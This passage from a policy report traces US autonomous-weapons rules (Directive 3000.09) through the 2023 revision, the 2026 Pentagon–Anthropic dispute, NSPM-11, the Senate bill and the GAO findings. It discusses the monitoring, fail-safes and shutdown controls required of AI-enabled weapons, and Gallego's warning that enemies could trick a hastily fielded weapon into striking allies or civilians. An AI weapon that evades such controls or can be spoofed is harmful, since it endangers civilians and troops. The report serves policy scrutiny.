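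The AI provisions apply the five principles that the department adopted in February 2020, which say that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Reviewers must now check that an AI-enabled weapon conforms to the principles, and designers must use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, is difficult to audit and explain because its inner workings are often opaque.

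In 2022, Gregory Allen of CSIS set out four things that the update needed to settle. Two were about explaining which weapons are autonomous and which need review. The new text includes a flowchart and, for the first time, a definition of "specific target group", which Scharre considered the most significant clarification in the document. Allen also asked what difference it makes if a weapon is "AI-enabled". Under the new text, the AI principles and some extra tests apply to such weapons, though the glossary doesn't define AI.

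Allen also asked whether a weapon must go through the full review again each time engineers retrain its machine-learning model on new data. He thought that would make the process insurmountable. He proposed that reviewers approve the retraining procedure and list the new features that would require another review. The drafters instead required a new review for changes that "substantially differ" from what officials had approved. Routine retraining should not require a new review under that standard, but someone still has to judge when retraining on data from a new battlefield has made a model substantially different.

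### Clarification or change of policy

On the day of the release, Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*. He said the aim was for people inside and outside the Pentagon to share an understanding of what the directive meant.

Kahn (2023) largely agreed in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, an analysis for Lawfare. Kahn thought the new definitions and procedures would help correct misreadings of the old text, and welcomed the requirement to review existing weapons when engineers add autonomy to them.

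Scharre's commentary supports Horowitz on the main structure but less so on the details. Moving a supervised weapon onto an uncrewed ship no longer requires approval from three very senior officials, which is a policy change, though a limited one. The testing standard also softened. The 2012 directive called for testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version called for them to "provide sufficient confidence". A new passage explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission. The new wording is more candid, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it gives reviewers more discretion.

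In February 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic agreed that the policy had not changed radically, but they saw that as the problem. They welcomed the geographic limit but objected that the department had still not explained what level of human judgment was appropriate and could still approve weapons that target people. The two groups wanted a ban on those weapons and on any weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control.

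The groups were less convincing about the new definition of an "unintended engagement". It now refers to force "against" unintended targets instead of force "resulting in damage" to them. The groups feared that the department would no longer try to prevent incidental harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. But the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, a phrase their quotation omitted.

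They also objected that the drafters had deleted several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners at a briefing on 30 January that this was for "technical accuracy", because people had asked how control differed from judgment. The deletion suited American diplomats, who had spent years resisting the word, but it changed less in substance. The groups' example was about losing control of a weapon to "unauthorized parties", such as hackers, and the new text still requires protection against their interference. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets.

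### The political declaration and the CCW

In February 2023, the month after Hicks approved the directive, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Countries that endorse it commit to norms such as respecting the laws of war and properly testing military AI. In an interview with Allen, published as CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz described these norms as the kind of good governance that Pentagon policy sets out in much more detail.

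By January 2024, 51 countries had endorsed the declaration, including the United States, but Russia, China, India, Iran and Pakistan had not. The Americans had won little support for a voluntary code of conduct in 2021. A declaration is easier to expand than a CCW agreement because no country can block the others from joining. Horowitz hoped that every country would eventually sign and said that the existing members might meet in the first half of 2024.

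In 2023 the United States also joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and other allies in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to the CCW's GGE. The articles would have prohibited weapons that the laws of war already rule out, such as those designed to attack civilians, and proposed precautions for the rest, including limits on targets, area and duration. These limits resemble those in the revised directive. The draft went beyond the American approach of 2018, which was to ask states to share their practices. It did not meet the campaigners' main demands, since it did not propose to ban all autonomous weapons that target people. By then, according to Human Rights Watch, more than 70 countries wanted a new treaty.

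### The policy in use and Replicator

In January 2024, Horowitz gave Allen his fullest account of the revision. He said it was "mostly a good governance move", meant to correct both the belief that the directive was a ban and outsiders' suspicion that the department was building "killer robots in the basement". He called the senior review "a huge bureaucratic lift" but argued that the department benefited from it more than anyone, because commanders will not use a weapon they cannot trust.

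He also explained that autonomy was becoming more attractive because both sides in Ukraine were jamming the radio links that pilots use to fly drones. Allen observed that a drone without its link is either useless or autonomous, and Horowitz agreed.

Horowitz was more definite about nuclear weapons. The department's Nuclear Posture Review requires human involvement in decisions about their use, and he invited other nuclear powers to make the same commitment. The Pentagon was therefore willing to set a minimum human role when it considered the stakes high enough, but it has not set a comparable one for conventional weapons.

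By then Hicks had started Replicator, a program that could put the directive under more pressure. She announced it in August 2023 as an effort to field thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within about two years to keep pace with China. Horowitz said it was as much about learning to buy and field equipment quickly as about drones. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, ran the program, and Horowitz's office helped choose systems that fit the strategy for competing with China. Horowitz believed that armed forces used to have to choose between precision and large numbers, and that cheap autonomy offered both.

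Replicator did not necessarily require any senior reviews. The directive doesn't apply to unarmed drones, however well they navigate by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review. In a large swarm, however, one person may be unable to select targets for every drone. In the Associated Press article *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control, but experts told him that faster data processing and communication between machines would inevitably reduce people to supervisors. The directive allows people to have only a supervisory role, but a supervised weapon built to attack would need senior review.

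Hicks's deadline left little time for two rounds of approval by some of the department's busiest officials. It is unclear whether any Replicator system was submitted to them for approval. In November 2023 a Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. The official who briefed campaigners that January had also declined to discuss individual systems, saying only that the department was "constantly having conversations" about which weapons the directive covered.

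## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

In early 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, an American AI company, over a question the directive already addressed. The department wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense but that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power them. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had the department designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

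Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which lets officials approve a fully autonomous weapon. But Amodei's objection was about reliability, and the directive already required evidence of that. An attack drone that used Claude to choose its own targets would have needed realistic testing and two rounds of senior approval, and it should have failed if Amodei was right. The dispute was therefore largely about who judges whether a weapon is good enough. The directive leaves that to the department's own officials, while Anthropic's terms would have given a supplier a say as well. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the department was using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon, so the question was also hypothetical as far as the public knows.

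### Ninety days to update the policy

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, or until about 3 September. The department must then review the directive every year to keep up with changes in AI.

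The memorandum gives few instructions about the new text's contents. The text must be consistent with four broad policies, two of which have competing aims. One directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another requires AI systems to be reliable, controllable and rigorously tested, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the department could keep, define or drop it without contradicting the memorandum's wording. The memorandum also says that no company may be able to switch off or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on, which reads like a response to the Anthropic dispute.

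The memorandum's 90-day deadline is short for a document of this kind. Horowitz's revision took about nine months from his arrival at the Pentagon to Hicks's approval, and the 2012 rulebook allowed about twice as much time as the memorandum did.

A search of news reports and the web on 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no new directive. The search did not include the Pentagon's own list of directives, so the department may have issued an update without publicity. There is no public record of who led the rewrite. Unless a new text has replaced it, the 2023 version, including its standard of human judgment, is still in force.

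Congress should know more than the public does, because a law passed in 2023 requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service, later laws require the department to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and to notify Congress whenever it waives the senior review. The waiver had been the easiest way around the review, and the directive itself did not require the Pentagon to tell anyone outside the department when it waived the review.

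The department has meanwhile moved quickly on the weapons. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for it in the 2027 budget. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reported that the department plans to choose the first commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working at a basic level by 1 October. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns the rules for approving autonomous weapons.

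### Gallego's letter

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected within a week of the memorandum. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could weaken safeguards and lead to weapons hitting American troops, allied forces or civilians in countries that host American bases. A host government might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into such a strike.

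Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They included whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger of such provocations, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone assigned to preventing civilian harm. He sent copies to the group's director, Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, and to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who takes part in the senior review.

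His point about deliberate provocation fits the directive, whose tests are already designed around an enemy who adapts. A developer in a hurry might cut those tests first, because they require people to keep inventing new ways to fool the weapon. But NSPM-11 does not order less testing. Its 90-day deadline applied to writing the policy, and whether Gallego was right to worry depends on the policy's text, which has not become public.

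Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to the news site NOTUS the following week. A defense official told the site in a statement that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department was repeating Colonel Pelini's mistake from 2021 while it was supposed to be rewriting the policy.

### Horowitz on the human in the loop

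Horowitz had tried to correct that mistake a year earlier in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), an article that War on the Rocks published on 22 May. Horowitz, who had by then returned to the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the words "human in the loop" do not appear in the directive and that his Pentagon office had left them out on purpose. He wanted officials to stop talking about loops because the word suggests that someone watches a weapon continuously, which is not true even of many ordinary missiles. He also denied that the directive bans any type of autonomous weapon, or restricts research, prototypes and experiments before a weapon enters the acquisition system.

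Horowitz thought these myths were slowing the military down because people avoided autonomy for fear of a bureaucratic ordeal. He wrote that the review used "a simple checklist" of requirements any weapon should be able to meet. In January 2024, while still in office, he had called the review a huge bureaucratic lift. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a short list of criteria can take years of testing to satisfy, but a program manager deciding whether to propose an autonomous weapon would probably pay more attention to the January 2024 description.

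In the article, Horowitz also explains what he considers appropriate human judgment more fully than the directive does. In one of his cases, a commander authorizes an attack and an operator launches a missile in an area without communications. The missile turns on its seeker, looks for a target with computer vision and destroys what it finds, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz says both the commander and the operator exercise human judgment, and that the missile differs from today's AIM-120 air-to-air missile only in having a smarter seeker. That understates the change if the operator has not picked out a target before firing, because the missile would then count as autonomous under the directive.

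A more difficult case involves a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, drones that accompany piloted fighters. A commander sends them into a war zone to attack enemy bombers, and they fire at the bombers they identify. That one decision could cover many attacks over an entire mission. Horowitz accepts this as long as tests have shown that the aircraft recognize the right targets, and he would hold the commander responsible. Human Rights Watch would not accept it because it wants a person in control of each attack.

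He was more cautious about autonomous tanks, which would meet such varied targets and surroundings that he expected people to supervise them closely and give them narrower missions. As a rule of thumb, he thought autonomy was easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Software may identify ships and aircraft very accurately, but deciding whether a particular person is a combatant is much harder. An updated directive could include guidance like this without setting a single level of control for every weapon, a requirement American officials have always resisted.

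Horowitz was less worried than Gallego when NOTUS asked him about the rewrite in June 2026. He trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons because it has to use them, but he thought Congress could help by passing a law that put people at the center of decisions to use force. His trust is reasonable where a faulty weapon endangers the troops who fire it. It is less reassuring about civilians, since a weapon can be reliable enough for its users and still make mistakes that harm others.

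### Software as the weapon

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the update should extend the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to any agent that can select and engage targets by itself, whether it is inside a munition or running as command software. They say people still read the directive as a policy about drones and missiles, although the decision to strike is moving into the software that directs them. Such software combines reports from many sensors, picks targets and assigns a drone to each.

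Part of this software is already in use. Ukraine has around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Its Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and acoustic sensors, and keeps friendly drones out of one another's way. But people still do much of the work. A strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. Bondar and Mande expect software to take over more of the steps, from detecting a target to choosing the weapon.

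The 2023 text may already cover some of what they describe. Software cannot count as an operator, so if it chooses a target and passes it to a drone, the two together would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. But the directive applies only to weapon systems, and a developer could argue that command software is not one. The CSIS definition would remove that argument.

Bondar and Mande's definition requires the agent to select and engage targets without a person, so it would not cover software that only recommends targets, such as a program that draws up a list on which an officer approves each one. Yet they say that under their definition the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The United States warned the GGE in 2018 about operators who approve whatever a computer recommends.

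The military already uses AI in this way. Claude reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran, according to NOTUS. Early in that war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that outdated data had reportedly labeled a military facility. The reporting does not establish that AI chose the school. Even if AI had chosen it, the senior review would not have applied to the software as long as a person selected or approved the target. Noah Tan raises a similar problem in Just Security with "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for systems in which AI agents propose plans to commanders. Tan asks the Pentagon to explain where these systems belong, but would rather tighten the definitions than overhaul the directive.

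Covering command software could also make the review harder to run, since engineers change software much more often than they change missiles, and each substantial change might need a new approval. Bondar and Mande, who want the United States to adopt autonomy faster, do not discuss how the review would keep up with these changes.

### The Senate's version

Five days after Trump signed the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defense bill that would turn much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the department would have to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to follow the 2023 review process. If the bill passed, Hegseth could no longer drop either requirement by rewriting the directive. The committee still supported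 autonomous weapons, urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft still does not define the phrase, but it lists features that a weapon must have. Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and stop it, and a fail-safe must allow manual control. The weapon must also send its controllers enough data to monitor it and record how it chose its targets. The department would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The directive has no comparable public list of incidents, and the bill might not create one either, but a shared record would let reviewers of a new weapon learn from the failures of an older one.

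If the requirement to supervise and intervene applies without exceptions, the bill is considerably stricter than the directive. It would rule out Horowitz's missile, which operators cannot call back, and any drone designed to keep searching for targets after jamming has cut its link. The committee may have intended only that operators be able to stop a weapon while they can still reach it. The final wording would need to make this clear, because the looser reading permits most of what the Pentagon wants to build, while the stricter one forbids some of the most useful of those weapons.

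The bill would ban using autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed on 2 June.

Most of the committee's language came from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly had also introduced proposals. One bill in the U.S. Congress, apparently Schiff's HALO Act, defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The committee's text refers to "ultimate human responsibility" in general, while this definition could allow a bill to assign duties to one identifiable officer. That would answer the old complaint that nobody might be accountable for a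 malfunction, although the highest-ranking officer may be far removed from the decision to fire.

The committee's bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told the site that any policy on this technology might be out of date within six months. That is an argument for the yearly review in NSPM-11, and against putting too much technical detail into a law that Congress would have to amend.

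### Whether projects follow the existing guidelines

The Senate draft would rely on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar staff shortage elsewhere in the department.

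The GAO asked officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically, how well they followed the six "Responsible AI" tenets in the Pentagon's 2021 memo. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four officials said their projects' requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field, which is not necessarily bad news, since finding risks is one purpose of the guidelines.

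Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The study also does not show that anyone broke the directive, which is binding, because the tenets are only guidance. It does raise doubts about the part of the directive that applies AI ethics principles to weapons, since the 2021 memo was meant to put those principles into practice. Officials told the GAO that they needed more access to people who understood the guidelines. The division responsible for teaching the guidelines was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and the GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

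The GAO published its findings on 14 October and recommended that the department address the shortage and define more clearly the duties of the office that oversees AI policy. The Pentagon agreed, but eight days later it had not made the changes. Hegseth had different priorities, and had said in a January speech that moving too slowly on military AI was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

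### The American position at the UN

The United States still did not support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations had called for one. American officials have argued since 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and spare civilians, and the CCW's consensus rule still allowed the United States to block a ban there. The voluntary declaration on military AI had 58 endorsements by late November 2024, seven more than in January.

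The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons. The GGE was still discussing draft text in 2025, including how to define the weapons, and in July 2026 Tan wrote in Just Security that the agenda's main goals remained unmet. Tan thought governments would find it even harder to agree on common rules if they could not settle their own definitions first. The rewrite is therefore also a diplomatic matter for the United States, whose delegates have relied on the directive's wording since 2014. In 2025 Horowitz still regarded the directive as a model for other countries. If the Pentagon deletes "appropriate levels of human judgment", American diplomats will need another answer to the states that want "meaningful human control".
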